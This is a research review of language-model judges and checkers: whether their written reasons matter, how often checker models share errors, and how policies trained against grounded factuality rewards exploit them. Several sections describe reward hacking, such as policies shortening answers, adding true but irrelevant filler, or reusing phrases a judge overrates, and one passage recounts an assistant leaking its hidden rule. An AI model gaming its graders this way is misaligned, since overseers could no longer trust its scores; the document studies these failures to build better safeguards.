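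DeCert also seems to reduce false statements. Sun, Bai and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important point about it was no longer true, then checked whether the judge still made the old claim, which would be a hallucinated judgment under the definition used here. With DeCert, the rate of such claims fell from 34.0% to 11.1% for a Llama judge and from 30.5% to 7.3% for a Qwen judge. But the researchers did not train a policy with their judges, and they acknowledge that better rationales do not necessarily show how a judge decides.

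### When people or models act on the reasons

The verdict-only view is much weaker when someone uses the critique itself. Suppose a model wrongly grants the refund on the opened game, and the judge correctly fails the answer but gives the invented 14-day limit as its reason. The fail still works as a training reward, but a model that uses the critique to revise its answer would look for a time limit that doesn't exist and leave the real mistake in place. Invented reasons would cause the same problem in CriticGPT's comments on code and DeepSeek's analyses of proofs. In the Critic-RM study, good critiques raised reasoning accuracy by 2.5% to 3.2% by helping to correct flawed steps.

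People also read a judge's reasons to decide whether to trust it. Singh recommends keeping the written evidence for this purpose but also showing the original answers to whoever makes the final decision.

### The experiment that would settle the matter

An experiment could settle the question by training copies of the same policy with two judges that give equally accurate verdicts but invent reasons at different rates. People would count the invented reasons, and several training runs with each judge would show how much of any difference was due to chance. Researchers should then test the trained policies on questions with known answers or have people grade their responses. They would also need to check the judges' verdicts on answers the policies write during training, because two judges can be equally accurate on a benchmark and still disagree on those answers.

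Lai and colleagues came close to testing whether an invented reason matters when the verdict is right. They trained two judges from Qwen3-8B, one with a reward for its verdicts and the other with a reward that also required its reasons to match a reference judgment. They then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy.

| Measure | Verdict-only judge | Judge also rewarded for reasons |
|---|---|---|
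| Right verdicts, HelpSteer3 | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| Right verdicts, RewardBench 2 | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| Right verdicts, PPE-Preference | 63.7% | 63.6% |
| Share of right verdicts with mismatched reasons, HelpSteer3 | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Policy's average on eight tests | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The judges were almost equally accurate, but the one with better reasons trained the better policy. Larger judges produced a similar gap (59.4 against 61.7), though the one with better reasons was also more accurate on RewardBench 2. Most of the gain came from WildBench and Arena-Hard, which language models grade. On the other six tests, the policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter judges averaged 53.9 and 54.8, and the policy from the judge with better reasons was worse at following instructions.

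Lai and colleagues also compared two existing judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which differed by less than one point in accuracy on each of the three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's right verdicts came with mismatched reasons, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward rose. The judges also differ in size and training, so the mismatched reasons are only one possible cause of this gap. Across all the judges in the study, the share of HelpSteer3 judgments with both a right verdict and matching reasons correlated with the policy's results at 0.95, while accuracy alone correlated at 0.37. These correlations rest on a handful of judges, several of which share a base model.

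The experiment does not isolate the effect of invented reasons, because a mismatched reason can be true but shallow. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference judgments, in some cases by summarizing human reviews, so the judge with better reasons had also learned from a stronger model. Each policy received only scores, so any real difference between the policies must have come from them. The two judges probably scored the policy's own answers differently in ways that the benchmarks missed. If so, poor reasons were a sign that a judge would score those answers badly. Testing whether invented reasons in particular are such a sign would require counting the false claims in both judges' rationales on those answers and comparing the counts with the errors in their scores.

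## Whether one language model can be trusted to check another

Counting the false claims in thousands of rationales would take people a long time, so researchers often have a second language model do it. Developers can also filter a judge's claims this way before using them. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the results.

The argument for trusting a model as a checker is that checking a stated claim is easier than finding a fault. To find faults in the refund answer, a judge has to consider every sentence of it, the whole refund page and anything the answer left out. A checker given the claim "the answer states a 14-day limit" only has to look for a time limit in the answer, so it could be more reliable than the judge even if both are the same model. Shao and colleagues relied on this argument when they replaced human labels with meta-verification, but their evidence that the judge's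 reasons improved came from the meta-verifier itself.

The argument against trusting a second model as a checker is that it can hallucinate too. It may report support that a passage doesn't give, or miss a qualification in it. Worse, whatever caused the judge to misread the answer may also affect the checker, which would then do badly on the claims it is supposed to catch.

### What a checker's errors do to 1,000 claims

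Suppose a judge's rationales contain 1,000 claims, of which 100 are invented. A checker catches 80% of the invented claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the valid ones. This leaves 20 invented claims and 810 valid ones, so the invented share falls from 10% to 2.4% (20 of 830). However, the checker removes more valid claims (90) than invented ones (80).

If shared errors cut the catch rate to 40%, 60 invented claims remain among the 870 accepted, or 6.9%. The checker now removes far fewer invented claims but still rejects 90 valid ones.

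In general, if f is the share of claims that are invented, c the share of those that the checker catches, and w the share of valid claims it wrongly rejects, then

invented share after checking = f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − w)]

A checker is less useful when few claims are invented. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were invented, the first checker would remove 16 of them along with 98 valid claims, so about six in seven of its rejections would be wrong.

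### How well current checkers do

LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* is a public test for checkers. It combines 11 datasets in which each item has a document, a claim and a label for whether the document supports the claim. In November 2026 the best systems had a balanced accuracy of about 79.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report one of these top results for a product their company sells. The product combines three unidentified commercial models, called Readers A, B and C, which they also tested individually. The table gives the results on a sample of 2,992 claims and applies them to the 1,000 claims above.

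| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Valid claims lost, of 900 | Invented claims left, of 100 | Invented share after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 95 | 32 | 3.8% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 99 | 33 | 4.0% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 183 | 21 | 2.8% |
| All three combined | 82.5% | 77.5% | 158 | 23 | 2.9% |

Readers A and B catch only two-thirds of invented claims and wrongly reject about 10% of valid ones. Reader C catches 80% of invented claims but wrongly rejects 20% of valid ones. A checker that caught 80% and wrongly rejected only 10% would be somewhat better than any of these. The labels are public, so the readers may have seen some of them in training, which would make the results look too good.

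Much smaller models can check some material nearly as well as large ones. MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically to compare claims with documents, was 83.1% accurate on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies, against 84.3% for GPT-4o (*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, 2025). But in *FISCAL* (2025), a larger version of MiniCheck had F1 scores of only 53% to 67% on three sets of financial claims. Developers should therefore test a checker on the kind of text they will use it for.

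FaithJudge comes closest to the checker in the example, but it relies on human annotations. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave a model nine other summaries of the same article, with human notes on the hallucinations in each, before it judged a tenth. With OpenAI's o3-mini, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries (81%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones (13%). Its balanced accuracy was 84.0%, whereas o3-mini without the notes reached 68.8% at best. The researchers chose these articles because existing detectors disagreed about them, so the summaries were unusually hard to judge. When a judge is used in training, however, people will seldom have annotated nine other judgments of the same answer.

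A checker's overall agreement with people can also be misleading. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 122 of 130 items (93.8%), but it rejected only one of the eight items the annotators had rejected. A checker that accepted everything would also have agreed with them on 122 items. Eight items is a tiny sample, but the example shows why developers need to know separately what share of bad items a checker rejects.

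### RuVerBench

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar skill on longer texts. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 human-labelled instances. In each, a model decides whether a piece of work meets a single rubric item. The work is either a research report, averaging about 7,000 tokens, or the record of a model's steps on a programming task, averaging about 49,000.

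Two groups of people labelled every instance independently. They agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The table compares the balanced accuracy of three leading models with the human average, measured against the final labels.

| | Research reports | Programming records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
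| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models did this task about as well as people, which supports the view that a narrow question is easier to answer reliably. The researchers had removed rubric items that were subjective, ambiguous or impossible to verify, so models would probably do worse on an ordinary rubric.

Tests that put several rubric items in one call give more evidence for asking narrow questions. Every model tested scored lower on the programming records, often by more than ten points, when it had to check four or five items at once. On the research reports, the effect was small and mixed.

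Splitting a text into claims is less clearly helpful. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 73.0% when it checked summaries claim by claim, but up to 77.4% when it judged each summary whole. The prompts also differed, so splitting may not be the only cause of the lower score.

The models tested on RuVerBench made two main kinds of error. They accepted partial evidence, and they added requirements that were not in the rubric, such as particular wording. Peng and colleagues illustrate the first error with an example condensed from a real case, in which an assistant must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The assistant refuses to paste a secret key but names the hidden rule as its reason. The judge passes the assistant because it kept the key secret. The second error is close to inventing a fault, so a model can make up objections even when it has a single, clearly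 stated question to answer.

### Five judges and no answer key

Without human labels, it is much harder to tell which checker is right. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, one based on Granite and one on Qwen, to coach dental hygiene students. Each model wrote 200 answers, and five judges flagged any that presented an invented or unsupported claim as fact.

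| Judge | Granite answers flagged | Qwen answers flagged | Flags that no other judge shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3 of 16 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.5% | 14.0% | 2 of 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% | 8 of 69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.0% | 20.0% | 15 of 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% | 39 of 121 |

The flag rates range from 3.5% to 39%, though those two figures are for different sets of answers. On the Qwen answers alone, Granite-4.2-30B flagged 9 and GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 78. They must have disagreed on at least 69 answers, and one of them was wrong each time, but the counts don't show which. GPT-6.1 Sol may have flagged inventions that the others missed, or it may have flagged sound answers.

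The 39 flags that only GPT-6.1 Sol raised could still be correct, because the other four judges could all lack the same piece of dental knowledge. DeShong and colleagues say that they cannot tell which judges are right without experts, who have not yet graded any of the answers. Their figures therefore measure how much the judges disagree, and only set a lower limit on how often at least one of them is wrong.

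### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that hundreds of models gave to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model tended to overrate weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had given the same one.

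Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among judges choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on about 92% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Suppose that a first model is wrong with probability p, a second with probability q, and their errors have correlation ρ. When the first is wrong, the probability that the second is also wrong is

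q + ρ · √(q(1 − q)(1 − p)/p)

If p and q are both 0.08 and ρ is 0.56, the second model is wrong about 60% of the time when the first is wrong, even though it is right 92% of the time overall. A catch rate of 40% is therefore plausible.

This calculation may exaggerate the problem. If the reference label for a pair is wrong, accurate judges will all seem to make the same error, so a few bad labels could account for much of an 8% error rate. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels, but on a group of weaker judges whose own errors were far more common.

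RuVerBench gives a more hopeful result. The errors of its three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on programming records. If overlap means the number of errors two models share divided by the number made by at least one of them, the second model would be right in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the cases the first got wrong. Models may share fewer errors when they have to find specific evidence in a text than when they decide which answer is better.

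None of these studies tested checkers on claims that a judge had invented. To do that, researchers would need to collect such claims, have people confirm that they are false, and compare how often a checker catches them with how often it catches false claims from other sources.

### A checker from another family

Using a model from another company is the simplest way to reduce shared errors, but it may not reduce them by much. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found an average correlation of 0.67 within model families and 0.53 between them. Among the strongest judges, Hossain and colleagues found practically the same correlation between Google's Gemini models (0.40) as between leading models from different companies (0.42).

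They found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open ones. But a checker needs to be accurate as well as different, and the small models averaged only 66% accuracy, against 89% for the leading ones. By the formula above, a small model would be right on about 57% of a leading model's errors, slightly more than the 52% for a second leading model. It would also be wrong on about 33% of the cases that the first model got right, compared with 6% for the second leading model.

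Switching to a different model also doesn't supply missing evidence. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that leading models fact-checked poorly from memory and did better when given carefully selected evidence.

### Several checkers voting

A vote helps less when the voters share errors. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

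k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, which is much like a factual consistency check. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6.

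Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On a second set, the panel did worse than the best model, at 77.7% against 84.2%. All nine models agreed on 319 items in the main set and were right on 90.9% of them, so unanimity is good evidence but not proof. People often disagree about these items too, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

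Tamber and colleagues also found that voting among three or four models did not beat the best single checker. The votes reached about 80% balanced accuracy, compared with 84.0% for o3-mini alone. Voting may still be sensible for a developer who lacks the human labels needed to find out which checker is best.

The rule for counting votes changes the kind of error as well as the number. GauntletScore counts evidence against a claim only if two readers agree. Compared with using Reader C alone, this rule accepted 2.7% more of the supported claims but caught 2.0% fewer of the unsupported ones.

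Having one model vote repeatedly, like averaging its scores, reduces only its random errors. On RuVerBench, most of the improvement came from the first three to five votes.

### Checks by a program

A program can avoid the shared-error problem because it doesn't read the text as a language model does. But it can check only certain kinds of claim:

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
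|---|---|---|
| Exact string matching | The refund page contains the quoted words. | The quotation supports the judge's conclusion. |
| Running code | A program gives the wrong output for a particular input. | The program works on inputs that nobody tried, or does what the user meant. |
| Formal proof | A formal statement follows from stated assumptions. | The formal statement means the same as the original prose. |

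Even a simple comparison can fail when wording varies. GauntletScore has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In the full test of 29,320 claims, this rule caught 29 unsupported claims but rejected 107 supported ones. Such a rule might reject "about a month" because the source has "30 days".

Checks run by software can still depend on a language model. If a model writes the test for a program or translates a proof into formal language, it may misunderstand the task in the same way as a model judge. The test or proof checker will then correctly check the wrong thing. Developers can reduce this risk by having people review the tests or translated statements, which are often shorter than the work itself.

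For matters of taste, developers still have to rely on a language model, a person or both.

### Human spot checks

People can judge any of these claims if they have the evidence and the expertise, but they are slow and make mistakes. Labelling RuVerBench took about 500 hours, or 12 minutes per instance, and the two groups still disagreed on nearly a tenth of the labels. Human spot checks are therefore better for measuring a checker's error rate than for correcting every error.

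The sample that people review has to include claims on which the judge and the checker agree. If people review only disagreements, they will never see a fabricated claim that both models accepted. They also need to review rejected claims to learn how many valid ones the checker is removing.

A small sample can easily give false reassurance. In the first version of the 1,000-claim example, 2.4% of the claims that pass the checker are invented, and someone who reviews 50 of them at random has about a 30% chance of finding no inventions. With the lower catch rate, when 6.9% are invented, the chance is about 3%. Estimating the catch rate takes more work. Measuring a rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points requires around 100 invented claims. If one claim in ten is invented, people would have to label about 1,000 claims to find that many, which would take 200 hours at RuVerBench's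 pace.

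## Whether grounding holds when a model is trained against the judge

A checker's error rate and a judge's accuracy are measured on answers collected beforehand, but a policy in training keeps writing new ones. Training makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, whether they are good or the judge has overrated them. The policy therefore moves towards answers that the judge overrates, which researchers call over-optimisation.

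Suppose the judge in the refund example credits any answer containing the words "under our refund policy" with explaining the 30-day window, even if it doesn't. If 2% of the answers in a test set contain those words, this flaw lowers the judge's accuracy by at most two percentage points. But in training, the judge rewards every answer that contains the phrase, so the model learns to use it more often. Once 90% of the model's answers contain it, the judge may be crediting up to 90% of all the model's answers with an explanation they don't give.

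Developers usually restrain the policy with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The policy then maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the policy before training, π is the policy now, KL measures how far apart their probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best under this rule gives an answer y the probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

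where r(y) is the reward. If β is 0.1 and the judge overrates an answer by 0.5, that answer gains a factor of e⁵, or about 148, over an equally good answer that the judge scores correctly. Real training stops well short of this point. But the penalty treats deserved and undeserved rewards alike, so raising β slows the learning of both.

Lai and colleagues saw a policy get much worse while its reward rose. A reference answer does not fully protect a judge either, since researchers found in 2025 that judges given a reference can still reward answers with no content.

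### A reward for the share of supported claims

When the reward is the fraction of an answer's claims that the source supports, as measured by a factual consistency check, the policy learns to write shorter answers. An answer with two claims, both supported, scores 1.0, while one with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9, even though it gives the reader seven more supported claims and only one unsupported claim.

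The policy learns to drop the claims it is less sure of. Suppose it could make ten claims, with chances of being right that range from 99% down to 60%. Its expected reward is the average chance over the claims it makes, so the best strategy is to make only the surest claim.

A policy can also keep its answers long by filling them with safe facts about something else. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe an early experiment at Meta in which they asked a policy who Leon Wildes was. The answer identified him as an immigration attorney, stated that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A checker would mark nearly all of the claims in this answer as supported.

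### Entailment rewards and image captions, 2023

Researchers ran into these problems before judges commonly wrote reasons. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, trained models to write one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. The reward came from an entailment classifier and was the logarithm of the probability that the article implied the summary. They combined it with a KL penalty and tried a weaker and a stronger setting. The results for their largest model were as follows:

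| Measure | Before | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries the classifier accepted | 63.9% | 94.7% | 83.2% |
| Summaries people found supported | 27.3% | 56.6% | 39.0% |
| Summaries people found to contain the important information | 61.6% | 78.0% | 70.6% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 | 20.1 |

The figures in the second and third rows come from human raters. Three raters judged each summary of 100 articles and rejected it for even a slight deviation from the article. The classifier's figure was 37 points above theirs before training and 38 points above after, so most of the improvement was real. This is the best evidence that a grounded reward can remain reliable when a model is trained against it, though the texts were very short and the classifier was given the source.

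The policy improved partly by including less detail in its summaries. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's decision changed as a summary changed during training, nearly always from rejection to acceptance. In 27 the policy had left out a detail, and in 13 it had made one less specific, for example by changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. The smallest model did this much more, and its summaries shrank to half the length of the human-written ones.

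Training could not remove unsupported claims that the classifier accepted, because the policy was not penalized for them. Among the 100 summaries from the weaker setting, a majority of raters judged 39 unsupported, and 28 of those had small additions such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador to Ireland, but the article did not give his job. The classifier accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it relied on background knowledge instead of the article.

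Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, trained a scalar reward model to score models' answers to questions about images. They trained it on crowdworkers' choices between 10,000 pairs of answers, with instructions to prefer the answer with fewer hallucinations. The reward model was itself poor at interpreting images and sometimes missed hallucinations, so the researchers gave it extra text about each image, usually five captions, so that it could detect answers that contradicted the text.

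Training against the ordinary reward model raised the policy's score for general quality from 86.3 to 93.4 but left its score on a 96-question hallucination test unchanged at 1.8. The policy had learned to write longer answers. When the reward model was also given extra text, including captions, the scores were 94.1 and 2.1. The captions may not account for all of the improvement, because the new method also penalised long answers and wrong answers to closed questions.

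GPT-4 gave both scores. For the hallucination test, its prompt included a list of the objects in each image and a human-written answer. Its hallucination judgments agreed with people's in 94% of cases, but this was measured on answers from two other models. A policy trained against a reward model might make errors that are harder for GPT-4 to detect.

### Adding detail and relevance

By 2025, researchers were using the same kind of reward on answers with dozens of claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues built theirs on VeriScore, a program that uses language models to split an answer into claims and compare each one with web search results. Their full reward is

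R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B

F is again the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims. The middle term rewards detail. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer over one from the original model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The extra 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also changes the ranking in the earlier example. An answer with two of two claims supported now scores 2/3, or 0.67, while one with nine of ten supported scores 9/11, or 0.82. When two answers have the same share of supported claims, the longer one scores higher.

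They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the best of its own answers, and then applied reinforcement learning with 4,000 questions. The table gives averages over six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Supported claims | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
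| Support only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Support and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Support and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The policy rewarded for support and detail (λ = 0.01) had the highest share of supported claims and far more supported claims per answer than the original model, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. They contained more general statements that were true but less relevant. Rewarding relevance lowered the share of supported claims by 1.6 points compared with rewarding support alone, and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. The researchers chose that version as their main model. Its hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. Nearly half of that drop came from the imitation stage before reinforcement learning, which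 lowered the rate to 44.1%.

No person checked these gains. The researchers used different models for training and testing. A small Llama model judged relevance during training, and the final tests used VeriScore's original claim extractor and verifier. But training and testing both used versions of VeriScore, so the policy could have benefited from mistakes common to both versions.

### A reward only when nothing contradicts the sources

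*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a binary reward. For each answer, a program retrieves passages from web pages saved in advance, and a language model looks for contradictions between the passages and the answer as a whole. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 if it finds none, so "I don't know" earns the full reward.

In principle, this reward gives a policy an even stronger incentive to say less. Suppose each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing. An answer with two claims then earns the reward about 90% of the time (0.95²), but one with ten claims earns it only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the reward were simply the share of supported claims, both answers would have an expected reward of 0.95.

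The reward also depends on what the passages cover. In the refund example, an answer with an invented 14-day limit gets 0 because the page gives 30 days. An answer with an invented law requiring every shop to give refunds gets 1 if none of the passages discusses refund law. Each training question had at least three web pages, which reduces these gaps in coverage but does not eliminate them.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards. The hallucination rate below is the share of claims without support for long answers. For short answers, it is the share that were wrong when the trained model could say it didn't know. AlpacaEval tests helpfulness.

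| Reward | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| No contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training against a judge that simply rated overall quality made the long answers worse. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. This supports grounding the reward. Both grounded rewards greatly reduced hallucination, but the one based on VeriScore made the policy much less helpful.

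On biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after), so the policy was mostly leaving out claims it would have got wrong. On short questions about obscure facts, the policy declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and when it did answer, its accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

The KL penalty partly explains why the policy did not retreat into very short answers. When the researchers set β to 0.001 in a separate experiment, the policy exploited the reward with brief, uninformative answers, and tripling β prevented this. They also stopped training if the score on any of ten tests of general ability fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why helpfulness fell so little. The VeriScore policy nevertheless lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score, so stopping early does not explain the whole difference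 between the rewards.

A binary reward that gave 1 to answers with a VeriScore above 0.5 still reduced helpfulness. A reward based on the share of claims that no passage contradicted also reduced it, because the policy shifted to true but less relevant statements. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that the verifier has to both assess the whole answer and give a binary result.

Qwen3-32B checked answers during training, and two OpenAI models extracted and checked the claims in the final tests, so the gains were again measured by language models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses both this reward and the VeriScore reward as baselines for its own method.

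### Rewarding coverage of particular points

Counting claims doesn't reveal whether an answer includes what the reader needs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had two language models list the required and optional points for each question, and a third merge the lists. A coverage score C then depends on how many points the answer includes:

C = 0.8 × (share of required points covered), if any are missing

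C = 0.8 + 0.2 × (share of optional points covered), if none are

An answer that includes four of the five required points scores 0.64, no matter how many optional points it adds. An answer that includes all five and half of the optional points scores 0.9.

For grounding, they used a binary score G, which is 1 only if the judge finds no unsupported or contradictory sentence. This is stricter than looking only for contradictions, because it also rejects unsupported claims such as the invented law about refunds. They trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 prompts with five combinations of rewards. The first three columns below come from FACTS Grounding, a test in which answers must rest on a supplied document, and average the verdicts of two judges. The last column is the trained model's win rate against a fixed model on creative-writing prompts.

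| Reward | Fully grounded answers | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44% | 60% | 9.5 | 20.8% |
| Grounding only | 81% | 43% | 4.6 | 10.8% |
| Grounding, detail and relevance | 71% | 55% | 8.9 | 20.6% |
| Grounding and coverage | 61% | 72% | 13.8 | 18.0% |
| Grounding, coverage and relevance | 58% | 75% | 15.4 | 29.2% |
| Coverage only | 25% | 85% | 28.4 | 37.6% |

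Training with a reward for grounding alone nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers but halved the number of factual sentences. A model based on DeepSeek-R1 shortened its answers so sharply within a few training steps that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. The policy trained only with a reward for coverage included nearly everything on the list, but three-quarters of its answers contained something unsupported.

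Wang, Yang and colleagues prefer the reward in the fifth row, 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1B, where B is again 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. It improved both grounding and coverage on this test. But a complete, well-liked answer with one invented sentence earns 0.5, the same as a fully supported answer that covers none of the points and loses the comparison. Whoever sets the weights must decide whether that is acceptable, and it may be for an essay but not for medical advice.

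These figures deserve more caution than those in the 2025 experiments, because the judges in the final tests used the same instructions as the judge in training. No people rated the answers. The overall averages for Qwen3-4B also exaggerate the loss of coverage. Most of the loss came from biographies written from memory. Coverage fell sharply on that task under every reward, even the one for coverage alone, so the researchers may have tested the original model differently there.

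A binary reward did little harm to helpfulness in one study but halved the creative-writing win rate in the other, and the reason is unclear. The stricter reward penalizes true statements that lack evidence, which gives the policy a stronger incentive to stay silent. The studies also used different tests, and Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training when general ability suffered.

Other methods protect detail differently. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. *Features as Rewards* (2026) bases its reward on the model's activations. The trained policy's answers mentioned 63.4 entities on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it had not simply learned to say less.

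### An independent comparison

Published gains may depend on the model and test. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of five methods, tested the results with VeriScore, and found no substantial improvement from any method. After training with the 2025 reward for support, detail and relevance, 34.2% of the model's claims in biographies were supported, compared with 35.1% without this training.

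This is a warning rather than a refutation, because Amatya and colleagues reproduced that method with about a tenth of the original training steps and adjusted only a small set of added weights. They also left out the reward for answers without contradictions and trained each method once on the common model.

Their results include a real case in which ranking policies only by their share of supported claims favors one that says almost nothing. FAITH, a method whose rewards suit short factual questions, produced the policy with the highest share of supported claims in biographies, at 37.4%. That policy made an average of 0.6 claims per biography, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model.

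The researchers also argue that the 2025 reward encourages "filler", meaning claims that are true but don't address the question. The reward rose with the number of such claims, and 36% of the biographies written by the policy trained on it contained at least one. But the other policies that wrote at length had filler in 36% to 46% of their biographies, so the comparison provides no evidence that this reward made filler more common, though a full-length training run might.

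### Retraining the judge, held-out judges and human audits

One safeguard against over-optimisation is to keep updating the judge. In earlier work that Roit and colleagues describe, people compared summaries from the current policy, and the developers retrained the reward model on these comparisons. This corrects the judge on the answers the policy now produces, including those the judge has begun to overrate. Sun, Shen and colleagues object that this is expensive and may not help a reward model that can't detect the error, so they supplied captions instead.

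Neither study compares a retrained judge with a fixed one. The closest evidence comes from MetaRM, the critique-scoring model that Wang, Wang and colleagues had to keep retraining. But if a language model supplies the new labels, retraining may teach the judge that model's mistakes.

A less demanding precaution is to test whether the reward still works on the trained model. *Features as Rewards* did this by comparing its reward on activations from the original model and from the trained one, and concluded that the trained model's activations were good enough to use alone.

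A judge held out of training can reveal gains that exist only in the training judge's scores. Roit and colleagues used a separate measure based on questions and answers about the text, which rose by 14 points, while the entailment classifier's acceptance rate rose by 31 and the human rate by 29. The held-out measure confirmed that the summaries had improved but did not reliably show by how much. It could also have missed a problem, since language-model judges often share errors. The same limit applies to the Qwen team's gains on Arena Hard, which were also scored by a language-model judge.

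The choice of evidence can affect results as much as the choice of judge. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty points for the policies that wrote at length, and the ranking of the methods changed. A gain that depends on one search engine may therefore be weak evidence that the answers are more truthful.

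Human audits are more informative, but of these training experiments, only the one on news summaries used people to measure the change in hallucination. Amatya and colleagues instead audited their checker, VeriScore. Two of them independently labelled 300 claims without seeing its labels. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A policy trained with such a checker would seldom gain reward from an invented fact, but would often lose reward for a true one that was hard to find online.

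An audit for over-optimisation should compare the policy's latest answers, especially those with the highest rewards, with its answers from before training. If the judge writes reasons, people should also count the merits it describes that the answers in each set don't have. None of these experiments did this. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues left out human checks because of the cost, citing an estimate of $4 per answer. At that price, checking 200 answers from before training and 200 from after it would cost $1,600.
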